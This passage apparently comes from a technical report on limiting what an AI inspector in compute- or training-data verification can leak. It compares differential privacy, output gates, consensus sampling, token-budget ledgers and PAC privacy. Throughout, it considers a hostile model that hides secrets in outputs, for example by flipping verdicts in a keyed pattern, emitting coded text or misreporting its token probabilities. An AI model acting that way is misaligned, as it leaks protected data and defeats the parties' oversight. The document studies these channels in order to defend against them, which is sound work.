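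Tests on known inputs can also estimate the leakage of a cooperative inspector, one that nobody has built or altered to deceive. Suppose a developer prepares one set of sample records for each of the four run sizes in the running example and runs the inspector 1,000 times on each. This estimates every entry in the four-row channel table to within about 3 percentage points, accurate enough to compare two inspectors or to calibrate added noise by simulation. The estimate holds for those four sets of records, and the developer has to repeat the tests whenever someone retrains the model.

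## Differential privacy compared with leakage bounds

Differential privacy guarantees that changing one record in a dataset changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where the designer chooses the number ε (epsilon). It dates from 2006 and is now a standard way to measure the risk of publishing statistics about people, according to Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*. They treat a differentially private algorithm as a channel from the data to the output, so one can compute ε from the same table as the leakage. But a small ε usually protects one record among many, while a small min-capacity (the largest min-entropy leakage over all priors) limits what the outputs reveal about the whole secret.

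### One record, many records or the whole secret

An algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every output y,

P(y|x) ≤ e^ε × P(y|x′)

Neighbouring datasets usually differ in one record. If ε is 0.1, changing one record can make an output at most 10.5% more likely. The limit is 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1, and 20 times as likely if ε is 3. For any finite ε, an output that is possible with one dataset is also possible with its neighbour.

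The meaning of ε depends on what counts as a neighbour. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) defines neighbours as datasets that differ by the addition or removal of one record. Replacing a record then takes two steps, so the limit for a replacement is e^(2ε). A guarantee also needs a unit of privacy, which OpenDP's *The Local Model* describes as the entity the guarantee protects, such as a person. A guarantee for single documents is much weaker for someone who wrote 50 of the documents in a training set.

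Differential privacy's guarantee is weaker for a group of records than for a single record. Changing one record multiplies an output's probability by at most e^ε, so changing d records, one at a time, multiplies it by at most e^(dε). This property is called group privacy. If ε is 0.1, the bound for an author of 50 documents is e^5, or a factor of about 148.

In the local version of differential privacy, any two possible secrets count as neighbours. Chrome, iOS and Windows have used it to collect statistics from users (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, *Beyond Epsilon*, 2026). Each device adds noise to its user's data before sending anything, so users don't have to trust the company. In an inspection, the developer's entire set of records would correspond to one user's data. Record-level privacy implies a local guarantee, because any two datasets of n records differ in at most n of them, but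 the local limit is e^(nε), which gives no protection with a million documents and an ε of 1.

### From ε to bits

A local guarantee limits min-capacity. Pick any secret x₀. Every entry in column y of the channel table is at most e^ε times C(x₀,y), so the largest one is too. Row x₀ sums to 1, which gives

Σ_y max_x C(x,y) ≤ e^ε × Σ_y C(x₀,y) = e^ε

The min-capacity is the logarithm of the left-hand side, so it is at most ε log₂ e, or about 1.44ε bits. In *Explaining ε in local differential privacy*, Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi (2024) interpret ε itself as a kind of capacity. Gonze and colleagues explain that e^ε is the largest factor by which a single observation can raise an attacker's gain. Min-capacity averages over the observations, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of that factor.

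The limit is lower when the secret has few possible values. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2015), in *On the information leakage of differentially-private mechanisms*, consider an attacker who knows every record in a database except one. If that record has v possible values, there are v possible databases and all of them are neighbours. The leakage about the record is then at most

log₂ (v e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε))

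In their example, each person in a medical database is affected, not affected or absent. With an ε of 1.35, the general limit is 1.95 bits and this one is 0.98 bits.

For an inspector with few possible verdicts, counting them often gives a tighter upper limit on leakage than either formula. In the running example, the noisy inspector's worst ratio between two secrets was 16, so its local ε is ln 16, or 2.77. The general formula, 1.44ε, gives a limit of 4 bits, and the formula for four secrets gives 1.75 bits. Counting the two verdicts gives 1 bit, and the actual min-capacity is 0.81 bits. For any two-verdict inspector, the general formula gives a limit below 1 bit only if ε is below 0.69.

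### A low leakage without a finite ε

A leakage bound does not imply differential privacy. The exact inspector leaks at most 1 bit, but it does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε, because a compliant developer can never get a False.

Even a tiny min-capacity does not guarantee differential privacy. Suppose a program holds a secret number, one of 1,001 possibilities, and prints one of the other 1,000 at random. The largest entry in each of the 1,001 columns of its table is 1/1,000. These entries sum to 1.001, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.001, or 0.0014 bits. But the program never prints the secret number, which again rules out any finite ε. This is the extreme case of a family of channels that Alvim and colleagues described in 2010 to show that capacity can approach zero while ε grows without limit.

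One answer from this program reveals little, since it rules out only one of 1,001 possibilities. But after 10,000 independent answers, there is about a 95% chance that the true number is the only one that has never appeared. The language models that revealed a secret number by avoiding it probably leaked it in the same way.

Alvim and colleagues (2015) attribute the difference to averaging, since leakage is averaged over outputs while ε depends only on the worst one. They suggest that differential privacy suits individuals, for whom one breach may be disastrous, and that average leakage could suit companies, which can spread the losses from occasional incidents. An AI developer can absorb the loss of a few log entries, as a company would, but if most of its value rests on one training method, a single breach that reveals the method may be disastrous, as it may be for an individual.

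### How much a private algorithm can reveal about a whole dataset

Record-level privacy does limit the leakage about an entire dataset, but the limit grows with the number of records. For n records with u possible values each, Alvim and colleagues prove that an ε-differentially private algorithm leaks at most

n log₂ (u e^ε / (u − 1 + e^ε))

bits of min-entropy, whatever the attacker's prior. The theorem applies to finite sets of datasets and outputs. Every combination of values must count as a possible dataset, and neighbours must differ in the value of one record. One of the u values can stand for "absent", so the theorem also covers people who might not be in the data.

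To prove this, they rearrange the channel table without changing its min-capacity or breaking the ε guarantee. The new table has a row and a column for each of the uⁿ datasets, and the same number M is the largest entry in every column and lies on the diagonal. An entry whose row and column differ in d records is at least M e^−dε, by group privacy. Each row has C(n,d)(u − 1)^d such entries. Since the row sums to 1,

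M × Σ_d C(n,d)(u − 1)^d e^−dε = M × (1 + (u − 1)e^−ε)ⁿ ≤ 1

The uⁿ column maxima sum to uⁿM, and the logarithm of this sum is the bound. An algorithm that randomises each record separately and publishes all the randomised records reaches this bound, so no smaller bound holds in general.

Barthe and Köpf (2011) had already used results from coding theory to connect ε to the leakage about a whole dataset. They proved an upper bound that depends on ε and the number of possible datasets. They also constructed differentially private channels whose leakage grows with that number, so no bound that depends on ε alone can hold for every differentially private algorithm. According to Alvim and colleagues, Barthe and Köpf considered only whether each person was in the data, which corresponds to u = 2. Their upper bound was not always exact, but their channels turned out to leak as much as any ε-differentially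 private algorithm can.

The table gives the limit for 100 yes-or-no records, which contain at most 100 bits.

| ε | Most an algorithm can leak about all 100 records | Most it can leak about one record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.0 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 1 | 54.8 bits | 0.55 bits |
| 3 | 93.0 bits | 0.93 bits |
| 5 | 99.0 bits | 0.99 bits |

At an ε of 5, an attacker with no prior knowledge of the data could have a better than even chance of guessing all 100 records correctly, and Alvim and colleagues call these settings unsafe. At an ε of 1, that chance is at most about one in 40 trillion, although more than half of the bits may have leaked.

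A gate that releases one of two verdicts limits the leakage about the same dataset to 1 bit. Alvim and colleagues also have a bound for algorithms with few outputs. For two outputs and yes-or-no records, it is

log₂ (2e^nε / (1 + e^nε))

With 100 records and an ε of 1, this bound is so close to 1 bit that record-level privacy adds practically nothing to the gate's limit on total leakage. Differential privacy helps only if nε is small. For the same 100 records, an ε of 0.01 lowers the limit to 0.55 bits.

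### Randomised response on a verdict

Randomised response is the simplest way to give a verdict a finite local ε. A gate passes on the inspector's True or False with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise releases the opposite. The two probabilities differ by a factor of e^ε. If the inspector never errs, the min-capacity is log₂(2e^ε/(1 + e^ε)). The table assumes that the rival initially put the probability of a violation at 10%.

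| ε | Min-capacity | Released verdict is wrong | Chance of a violation after a False | Answers needed for a 99% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 bits | 47.5% | 10.9% | about 2,200 |
| 1 | 0.55 bits | 26.9% | 23% | 23 |
| 3 | 0.93 bits | 4.7% | 69% | 3 |

With an ε of 0.1, the verdict is almost a coin toss and the rival learns practically nothing about compliance. With an ε of 1, more than a quarter of violators get a clean report, and inspections of 100 compliant developers produce about 27 false alarms. Any accused developer can blame the noise. That deniability encourages honest answers in a survey about drug use, but an inspection is supposed to take it away from violators.

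A better choice of noise would not solve this. Alvim and colleagues prove that if all the answers are neighbours and equally likely, no ε-private method is right more often than randomised response. The designer could make false alarms rarer than missed violations, but differential privacy limits this too, because the answer False can be at most e^ε times as likely for a violator as for a compliant developer. If only 1% of compliant developers may face a false alarm, the inspection can catch at most 2.7% of violators with an ε of 1, and at most 20% with an ε of 3. Catching 95% of them takes an ε of at least 4.55. At those rates of detection and false alarm, the min-capacity is 0.96 bits, hardly less than the 1 bit of a gate without noise.

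Noise is less of an obstacle if the receiving party wants a statistic about many sites. With an ε of 1 and 1,000 data centres, randomised response would let the party estimate the share of violators with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. It could learn that about a tenth of the sites were breaking the rule, but not which ones. That would not be enough for a treaty mainly meant to find a single dangerous training run.

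The rival can also repeat the question. If the gate adds fresh noise each time, the majority of 23 answers will be correct 99% of the time at an ε of 1. Differential privacy accounts for this correctly. An ε₁-private answer and an ε₂-private answer are together (ε₁ + ε₂)-private, so 23 answers have a total ε of 23, which allows the rival's odds to change by a factor of up to nearly ten billion. The gate could store its first noisy verdict and repeat it, but then a wrong verdict would remain wrong. It would also have to recognise the same question in different words. Otherwise, the rival could ask whether the run exceeded the limit, whether it broke the agreement and whether it was larger than the treaty allows, and get an answer with fresh noise each time.

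Two methods with the same ε can also leak different amounts. Gonze and colleagues calculate the min-capacities of seven local methods, including randomised response and optimised unary encoding. Applied to a verdict, optimised unary encoding releases two flags, one for compliance and one for violation. It raises the correct flag half the time and the other with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). Half the time it raises both flags or neither, which reveals nothing, and otherwise it is equivalent to randomised response. With an ε of 1, both methods allow the same worst-case factor of 2.7, but by Gonze and colleagues' formulas the min-capacity is 0.55 bits for randomised response and 0.30 bits for optimised unary encoding. They warn that a method with a higher ε can even have a lower min-capacity. An inspected party that cares about the total leakage should therefore ask for both ε and the min-capacity.

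### Secrets that record-level privacy lets through

Record-level privacy is meant to let through accurate facts about the whole dataset, which statisticians want to publish but AI developers often want to keep secret. Suppose a training set has a million documents, and the rival asks how many contain computer code. Replacing one document changes the count by at most 1, so a little noise can hide any single document. For counts, Alvim and colleagues discuss geometric noise, which adds or subtracts a random whole number. Each further step from the true count multiplies the probability by e^−ε.

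With an ε of 1, the released count is exactly right 46% of the time and is off by less than one document on average. Its min-capacity is about 18.8 bits, compared with 19.9 for the exact count. The noise protects every document but removes only about 1 bit of what the count reveals about the developer's mix of training data, which may have taken years of experiments to find.

Record-level differential privacy protects a model's architecture even less. The number of layers does not depend on any one training document, so a program can publish it exactly and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0.

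Computing power is a similar case. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, and each record is the monthly log of one chip, which can show at most 720 hours of use. The total can be as high as 7.2 million chip-hours. Noise of about 720 chip-hours, or one part in 10,000 of that maximum, is enough for an ε of 1, so the rival would learn the total almost exactly. For the same reason, record-level privacy barely reduces the accuracy of an inspection that reports only whether the total exceeded a limit, because the noise would almost never change the verdict on a developer that was 1% over.

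The choice of record can also keep the inspection from detecting violations. If each record describes a whole training run, an illegal run changes only one record, which is the kind of change differential privacy is designed to hide. At an ε of 1, an inspector with a 1% false-alarm rate could again catch at most 2.7% of such violations. The parties should therefore make the record something much smaller than a violation, such as a person, a document or a chip.

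### One person's record and a limit on the total

A limit on the number of outputs has the opposite gap. It covers architecture, compute and every other secret of the developer, but it doesn't prevent the leaked bits from all being about one person. A single True can reveal that a named person's medical file is in the training set. The 80 bits of a 40-question session could pick one person out of eight billion with 33 bits and use the other 47 for facts about that person. Under differential privacy with an ε of 1 for the whole session, an attacker that starts out 50% sure the person's file is there could end up at most 73% sure, even if it knew every other record.

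That protection assumes that the person's information appears in only one record. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) notes that differential privacy, by design, does not rule out disclosure through correlated data. If the training set contains 50 copies of someone's private message, the relevant limit is the one for a group of 50 records. If a medical database includes a person's relatives, a statistic about the family can reveal something about that person even when their own record is missing. A limit on min-capacity still holds in these cases, but it allows all the permitted leakage to be about one person.

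The guarantee a developer needs depends on whose secrets are in the records. An output gate is enough for chip logs and training code with no personal data, where noise would mainly make the verdicts worse. Record-level privacy is enough for a statistic about users that reveals nothing valuable about the company. A training set full of private messages or medical files needs both protections.

Suppose a rule limits how many medical files a training set may contain. A program counts them, adds geometric noise and releases only which of four bands the noisy count falls into. The band reveals at most 2 bits about the developer. It also keeps the ε of the noisy count, because processing an output afterwards cannot weaken differential privacy. The program has to add the noise before rounding to a band. Otherwise, one file could move the exact count into the next band, and the noise would have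 to be large enough to hide the difference between bands.

The two budgets add up separately. Forty such questions can reveal 80 bits about the developer. Keeping their total ε at 1 means giving each question an ε of 0.025, which raises the average error from less than one file to 40. In a training set of a million documents, an error of 40 is still negligible unless the count is very near the edge of a band.

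### Who adds the noise

In the usual form of differential privacy, a curator holds everyone's data and adds the noise, and OpenDP says that users place all their trust in that curator. An opaque inspector is a poor choice for this role because the parties can't check that its noise is random. Suppose they tell a model to reverse 27% of its verdicts at random. A hostile model could instead choose which verdicts to reverse, encoding a secret in a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. Repeated tests could confirm the error rate, but not that the errors are unpredictable. A single released verdict can't confirm even the error rate, since it looks the same with or without noise.

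The developer could add noise to its own records before the model reads them, as phones do in local differential privacy. But the receiving party would then have to trust the developer not to erase a violation and call the change noise. NIST also describes a compromise in which intermediaries shuffle many people's noisy reports so that each report needs less noise, but an inspection of one developer has no other reports to shuffle with its own.

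The output gate can provide a local differential privacy guarantee by applying randomised response. With an ε of 1, it releases True with a probability of 73% when the inspector returns True and 27% when it returns False. For any set of records, the overall probability of releasing True is an average of these two numbers, so it lies between them, and the same holds for False. The probability of releasing either verdict therefore differs by a factor of at most about 2.7 between any two sets of records, even if the inspector uses its verdict to leak information. Like a limit on the number of outputs, a local guarantee needs no assumption about the model.

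Record-level privacy is harder to enforce from outside, because the right amount of noise depends on how much one record can change the inspector's answer. Nobody can establish the size of that change for an opaque model that reads all the records together. A single document with planted instructions might change the model's count from zero to a million. To cover that possibility, the gate would need noise of about a million, which would make the count useless.

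The parties can avoid this problem by giving each document to a fresh copy of the model that sees nothing else and may answer only 0 or 1. The gate adds up the answers and then adds the noise. Whatever the model does, one document can change the total by at most 1. This also limits a hostile model's ability to encode a message in the total, since no copy sees what the others have read. A hostile model could still count the wrong thing, such as documents that mention a certain supplier. The method also works only for questions that can be answered one document at a time, so it can't be used to check whether two training runs were really parts of one larger run.

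Both parties have to check the gate's source of randomness. A developer that could predict the random numbers might time its inspections so that the gate reversed a False, and a rival that knew them could remove the noise. To prevent this, each side could supply a secret random number, and the gate could use their sum, wrapping around at a fixed maximum. If either number is random, so is the sum, and neither side can work it out from its own number alone. The parties can never publish the numbers to prove that the gate behaved properly, because that would reveal the true verdict, so they have to check the gate's code and hardware beforehand.

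Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, describe hazards in turning the mathematics of differential privacy into software. In announcing the guidelines, NIST says that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well, and gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could be re-identified from a database. An inspection certificate that states only "ε = 1" would leave a developer with the same difficulty. The certificate should also state what counts as one record, whether ε covers one answer or the whole series of answers, and which checked component adds the noise.

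## Bounding richer answers with a secret-free reference or added noise

An output gate suits verdicts better than explanations. Suppose the inspector returns False and the rival wants a paragraph explaining why. A paragraph of 200 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 100,000²⁰⁰ possible wordings, which limits the leak to about 3,300 bits, enough for a dozen 256-bit keys. Most of those wordings are gibberish that no honest inspector would write, but the count includes them. To prove a smaller limit, one can compare the paragraph with what a model that had not read the records might have written, or add noise scaled to how much the answer varies between secrets.

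### A reference that has not read the records

Let p(y) be the probability that a reference model writes the text y. The reference may see the question and anything else the rival already has, but not the secret. Suppose that, whatever the secret x is, the inspector is at most R times as likely as the reference to write any given text:

C(x,y) ≤ R × p(y)

The largest entry in column y of the channel table is then at most R × p(y). The reference's probabilities sum to 1, so

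Σ_y max_x C(x,y) ≤ R × Σ_y p(y) = R

and the min-capacity is at most log₂ R bits, however long the text is. Counting outputs is a special case. If the reference picks each of m outputs with equal probability, no inspector can make an output more than m times as likely, and the limit is log₂ m.

The reference model cannot leak the records as long as the parties keep them away from it during both training and use, so nobody has to understand or trust the model.

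The reference can also take the verdict as input, since the rival receives it anyway. With four possible verdicts and an R of 1,024, the verdict and its explanation together leak at most 2 + 10 = 12 bits. Ten bits are too few to name one file out of a million that are equally likely under the reference, which takes 20 bits, so most of the explanation would be generic text. Differences in style also count toward the ten bits. If the inspector makes each of 200 tokens 10% more likely than the reference does, the ratio for the whole paragraph is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, which is 27.5 bits.

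### Consensus sampling

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) enforce a limit on this ratio by rejecting suspicious texts. They start with k models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws a text from it and calculates the probability that each of the k models would write that text. It releases the text with probability

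(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

and otherwise tries again. After R failed rounds it abstains.

Suppose two of three models are safe, and the third always writes the same text, which encodes a key. If each safe model writes that text one time in a billion, the algorithm accepts it with probability of about three in a billion. It always accepts a text that all three models consider equally likely.

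In each round, the chance of releasing a given text is the average of the s lowest probabilities, which is no higher than the safe models' average. Over R rounds, the chance is at most R times the safe models' average. Abstaining is another possible output, with probability at most 1. If the safe models' probabilities don't depend on the hidden message, the column maxima therefore sum to at most R + 1, and Kalai and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the output and the message is at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With four rounds, that is 2.3 bits.

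If the safe models have read material related to the secret, as three inspectors that have all read the developer's records would have, their own answers may already reveal some of it. For this case, Kalai and colleagues instead prove a limit on maximal leakage, in which log₂(R + 1) bounds only the leakage beyond what the safe models would reveal. The limit also requires at least s of the inspectors to be honest, which nobody can check.

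The parties can avoid both problems by including one model that has never received the records and setting s to 1. The algorithm then releases any text at most R times as often as that model would write it, whatever the other models do. However, Kalai and colleagues note that with s = 1 an adversary can force the algorithm to abstain.

They tested consensus sampling on images. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary samples from an image model, and a third hid a 20-digit card number in its images. A decoder could recover the number from all of the third source's images, but the algorithm never released any of them. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate reaches 12%. The test was also easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so gave each image the same probability.

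Separately trained language models often agree very little about long texts, so the algorithm would nearly always abstain. Kalai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models agree this little even when their training methods are identical. Models agree much more easily on a yes-or-no answer, but a gate already limits that answer to 1 bit. More rounds reduce abstention, but a 20-bit limit can take about a million rounds. Kalai and colleagues also describe a variant that accepts texts up to 2ᴸ times as readily and leaks at most L more bits.

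### Why the gate has to draw the tokens

All of this depends on knowing the inspector's true output probabilities. If a hostile model could report its own probabilities, it could write the coded text every time but report a probability of one in a billion. The safe models' probabilities for that text would match the reported one, so the algorithm would release it.

A gate can prevent this by taking the model's probabilities for the next token and drawing the token with its own random numbers. The token is then drawn from the stated probabilities, even if the model chose them to signal. This does not work if the parties can reach the model only through a company's interface that returns finished text.

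### A ledger that charges for each token

In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) apply a reference model one token at a time. A small model on the user's device reads a private document, while a stronger model in the cloud receives only the question or an approved extract. The cloud model helps write the answer and receives the result, so it corresponds to the receiving party, and the device to the inspector and its gate.

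The cloud sends its probabilities for the next token, and the device uses them to build the reference. The device then shifts these probabilities towards the tokens that the private document supports, and draws a token. A ledger on the device records the size of the shift, which is the average, under the shifted probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of shifted to reference probabilities. Yuan and colleagues use the natural logarithm, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

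Every answer has a budget of β nats. For example, if the reference gives "Yes" and "No" equal probability, shifting them to 90% and 10% uses 0.37 nats, and making "Yes" certain uses 0.69. Each digit of a random code uses 2.3 nats, because the reference can't predict it, so a six-digit code uses 13.8. The device makes the largest useful shift that the remaining budget allows. Once the budget runs out, the rest of the text comes from the reference alone.

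Yuan and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the private document and everything the cloud receives, apart from timing, is then at most β. If a secret has m equally likely values, the cloud's chance r of guessing it satisfies

r ln(rm) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − 1/m)) ≤ β

The table applies this to a six-digit code, which anyone can guess with a probability of one in a million. The last column shows the limit for a stricter ledger, which would count, for each token, the logarithm of the largest ratio instead of the average. With that rule, no complete answer could be more than e^β times as likely as it is under the reference.

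| Budget | In bits | Best chance of guessing the code, average charge | Best chance, largest-ratio charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 nats | 0.009 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 4 nats | 5.8 | 34% | 1 in 18,000 |
| 16 nats | 23 | 100% | 100% |

With a budget of 4 nats, the cloud could therefore still guess the code about a third of the time, because a limit on mutual information allows rare but complete disclosures. A budget of 16 nats guarantees nothing, because the whole code contains only 13.8 nats. Yuan and colleagues' ledger can also limit these rare disclosures by using stricter measures than the average, but they warn that this makes the answers worse.

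### The planted-secret audit

To test the system, Yuan and colleagues hid a random six-digit code in each of 96 documents. Half of the questions asked for the code and half were ordinary. In each half, the code never reached the cloud other than in the answer in 48 sessions, which gives a 95% upper bound of 6.1% on the rate. Without a budget, the answer contained the code in 46 of the 48 sessions that asked for it. With a budget of 4 or 16 nats, it never did. The result for 16 nats is only empirical, since the theorem would allow the code to appear every time.

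The audit also found a leak in a common method for speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. When the small model had read the document, the final answers never contained the code, but in 5 of 48 sessions all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts. A certificate for only the finished text would not have covered this leak. In Yuan and colleagues' design, the device sends only the answer so far.

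The ledger suits an opaque inspector because it deducts from the budget based on the final probabilities, however they were produced. A hostile small model could propose any shift and would still run out of budget. This holds only if the ledger and the random draw run in checked code outside the model. The guarantee doesn't cover response times, so the gate would still have to keep those constant. Budgets add up across answers, and Yuan and colleagues recommend one ledger per document.

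### What a budget does to the answers

How much the answer's quality drops depends on how much of the answer has to come from the secret. Yuan and colleagues gave the system 300 school mathematics problems and hid every number from the cloud. The table shows results from one run with a small model with half a billion weights.

| Budget per answer | In bits | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nats | 23 | 1.3% |
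| 32 nats | 46 | 6% |
| 64 nats | 92 | 49% |
| Unlimited | no limit | 75% |

The answers averaged about 290 tokens, so counting would give a limit of around 5,000 bits. The proven limit of 92 bits is far lower, but enforcing it loses a third of the correct answers, partly because worked solutions keep repeating the private numbers. An inspector could work through the problem behind the gate and release only the conclusion.

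Yuan and colleagues also had the cloud write a program that the device ran privately on the real numbers. This solved 69% of the problems and sent nothing about the numbers to the cloud. In an inspection, though, the receiving party needs the result, so whatever it reveals would have to be counted.

For short questions about private documents, the median answer used 10 nats even without a budget, so a limit of 16 nats changed little. A developer could accept a 16-nat budget for a long experiment log, but not for a log that contains a short password.

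### PAC privacy: noise matched to the variation

Added noise can limit leakage without a reference model. In *PAC Privacy* (short for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory), Xiao and Devadas (2022) treat the system as a black box that outputs one or more numbers. They draw many sample secrets from a known distribution, run the black box on each and measure how much the outputs vary. They then run it on the real secret and add noise matched to that variation.

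For a single number with variance σ², adding bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise with variance τ² limits the mutual information to

I ≤ ½ ln(1 + σ²/τ²)

Setting τ² to σ²/(2B) keeps this below a budget of B nats. Suppose an inspector estimates what share of a developer's training documents contain computer code, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across the sample training sets. A budget of 0.5 nats then requires noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a budget of 0.01 nats requires 14 points. If the system outputs several numbers, the method adds more noise in the directions where they vary more.

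Stable systems therefore need little noise. Xiao and Devadas applied the method to the 24,790 weights of a small network that reads handwritten digits. Limiting the leakage about its training data to 1 nat reduced its accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%. When they published the average of a large set of photographs, differential privacy's worst-case analysis required 63 times as much noise as their method for the same limit. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) describes a tighter bound on the mutual information than automatic PAC methods normally use.

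The limit is on mutual information, so it has the same weakness as the ledger's limit. If a rival initially has a 1% chance of guessing something, 1 nat of information can raise that chance to 36%.

### The need for a known distribution

PAC privacy assumes that the real secret comes from the same distribution as the samples. Xiao and Devadas say it does not apply when nobody can simulate or access the process that generates the data. An inspected developer has only one architecture, one set of chip logs and one history of training runs. There is no agreed population of developers to sample from, and samples the developer invents may not match what the rival believes.

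This approach also limits only the average leakage over the distribution. Suppose a hostile inspector outputs 0 for every ordinary training method and 1,000 for one rare method. If the rare method never appears in the samples, the measured variation is zero and the noise will be small. Xiao and Devadas handle this sampling error with a minimum amount of noise and a stated confidence level, and they assume that the output cannot exceed a known size. These measures do not limit what the rare output reveals.

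Limiting leakage without the assumption about the distribution requires a lot of noise. Xiao and Devadas prove that, for small v, Gaussian noise must have a size of order r√d/√v to limit leakage to v nats for every system and every prior, where d is the number of outputs and r is their largest possible magnitude. They say that this much noise generally makes the output useless.

A developer can create a known distribution by picking half of its documents at random and letting the model learn only from those. The secret is then which half it picked. But this protects only the selection, not facts that every selection would reveal.

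### Many answers from one secret

As with verdicts, adding up the leakage measured for each noisy answer can understate the total when the answers concern the same secret. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, solve this by tracking what a perfectly informed adversary would believe after the earlier answers. Before each new answer, they match the noise to how the output varies under those beliefs, and they prove that the total leakage is then at most the sum of the budgets for each answer.

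In Zhu and colleagues' test on small photographs, an image classifier was right 87.79% of the time with a budget of 2⁻³² nats per answer. A million answers use 0.00023 nats, which limits a rival to a 51.08% chance of telling whether a particular photograph was in the training data, compared with 50% by guessing. They assume that the rival has no side channel.

### PAC privacy for generated text

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, extended this method to text. They grouped 2,064 private records, nearly all encyclopedia articles, into 128 overlapping sets called worlds, with each record in exactly 64 of them. For each world, they trained a small set of extra weights on top of GPT-2-small, an early public language model. One world is chosen at random as the real one, and its identity is the secret.

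For each token, the public model proposes 200 candidates and every world votes for one. The system adds noise to the real world's vote according to how much the worlds disagree, then releases the winning token. When all 128 worlds agree, the vote reveals nothing about which world is real, so the system adds no noise. The worlds all agreed at 83.4% of positions when each voted for its most likely token. With a budget of b nats per token, T tokens leak at most bT nats.

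The public model predicted the next token correctly 38.2% of the time, and a model trained on all the articles did so 43.9% of the time. With a budget of 2⁻³² nats per token, the private system reached 42.4%, or 74% of the possible gain. It kept 84% of the gain when it sampled its tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. A million tokens allow the same 51.08% chance of detecting a record. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani measured leakage of only about 17% of the amount counted against the budget, probably because unanimous tokens leak nothing but still use up the budget. Running 128 worlds made the system five times slower than a single model. At matched privacy levels, the private system kept 98% of its possible accuracy gain, while a system based on differential privacy kept at most 56%.

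The limit holds even if the models behind the votes are hostile. Any vote that depends on which world is real creates disagreement, and the system adds noise to match. But the limit protects only the secret of which of the 128 worlds is real, which is 7 bits. A training method described in 20 of a developer's records would almost certainly be in every world. The votes could then agree on it, and the system would release it without noise.

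Even text that appears in only one record may be released. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made the 64 worlds that contained a planted string vote for it, with a budget of 2⁻¹⁶ nats per token. The system released the string about half the time whether or not the real world contained it, so a reader could see the string but could not tell whether it was in the real world. That may be acceptable if the danger is that someone learns whose medical file a model was trained on, but not if the string is a trade secret, because its release is the harm the developer wanted to prevent.

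To protect a larger secret this way, a developer could write 127 sets of fictitious records, run the inspector on these and the real set, and match the noise to the differences between its answers. The limit would apply to a rival that found all 128 sets equally plausible. If the rival's spies had already ruled out most of the fictitious sets, its prior would be different and the noise might be too small.

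### Checking that someone added the noise

An outsider may also want proof that the system's operator added the right noise. *PAC to the Future* (Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show that it computed something correctly without revealing its private inputs. The server proves that it used the PAC method to derive the noise from the data and that it added this noise to the result, while keeping the data and the noise settings secret.

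Repetto and colleagues apply this to database statistics and to two simple machine-learning methods, one that groups data and one that classifies it. They do not apply it to language models. For an AI inspector, the output gate could add the noise, as it does in randomised response.
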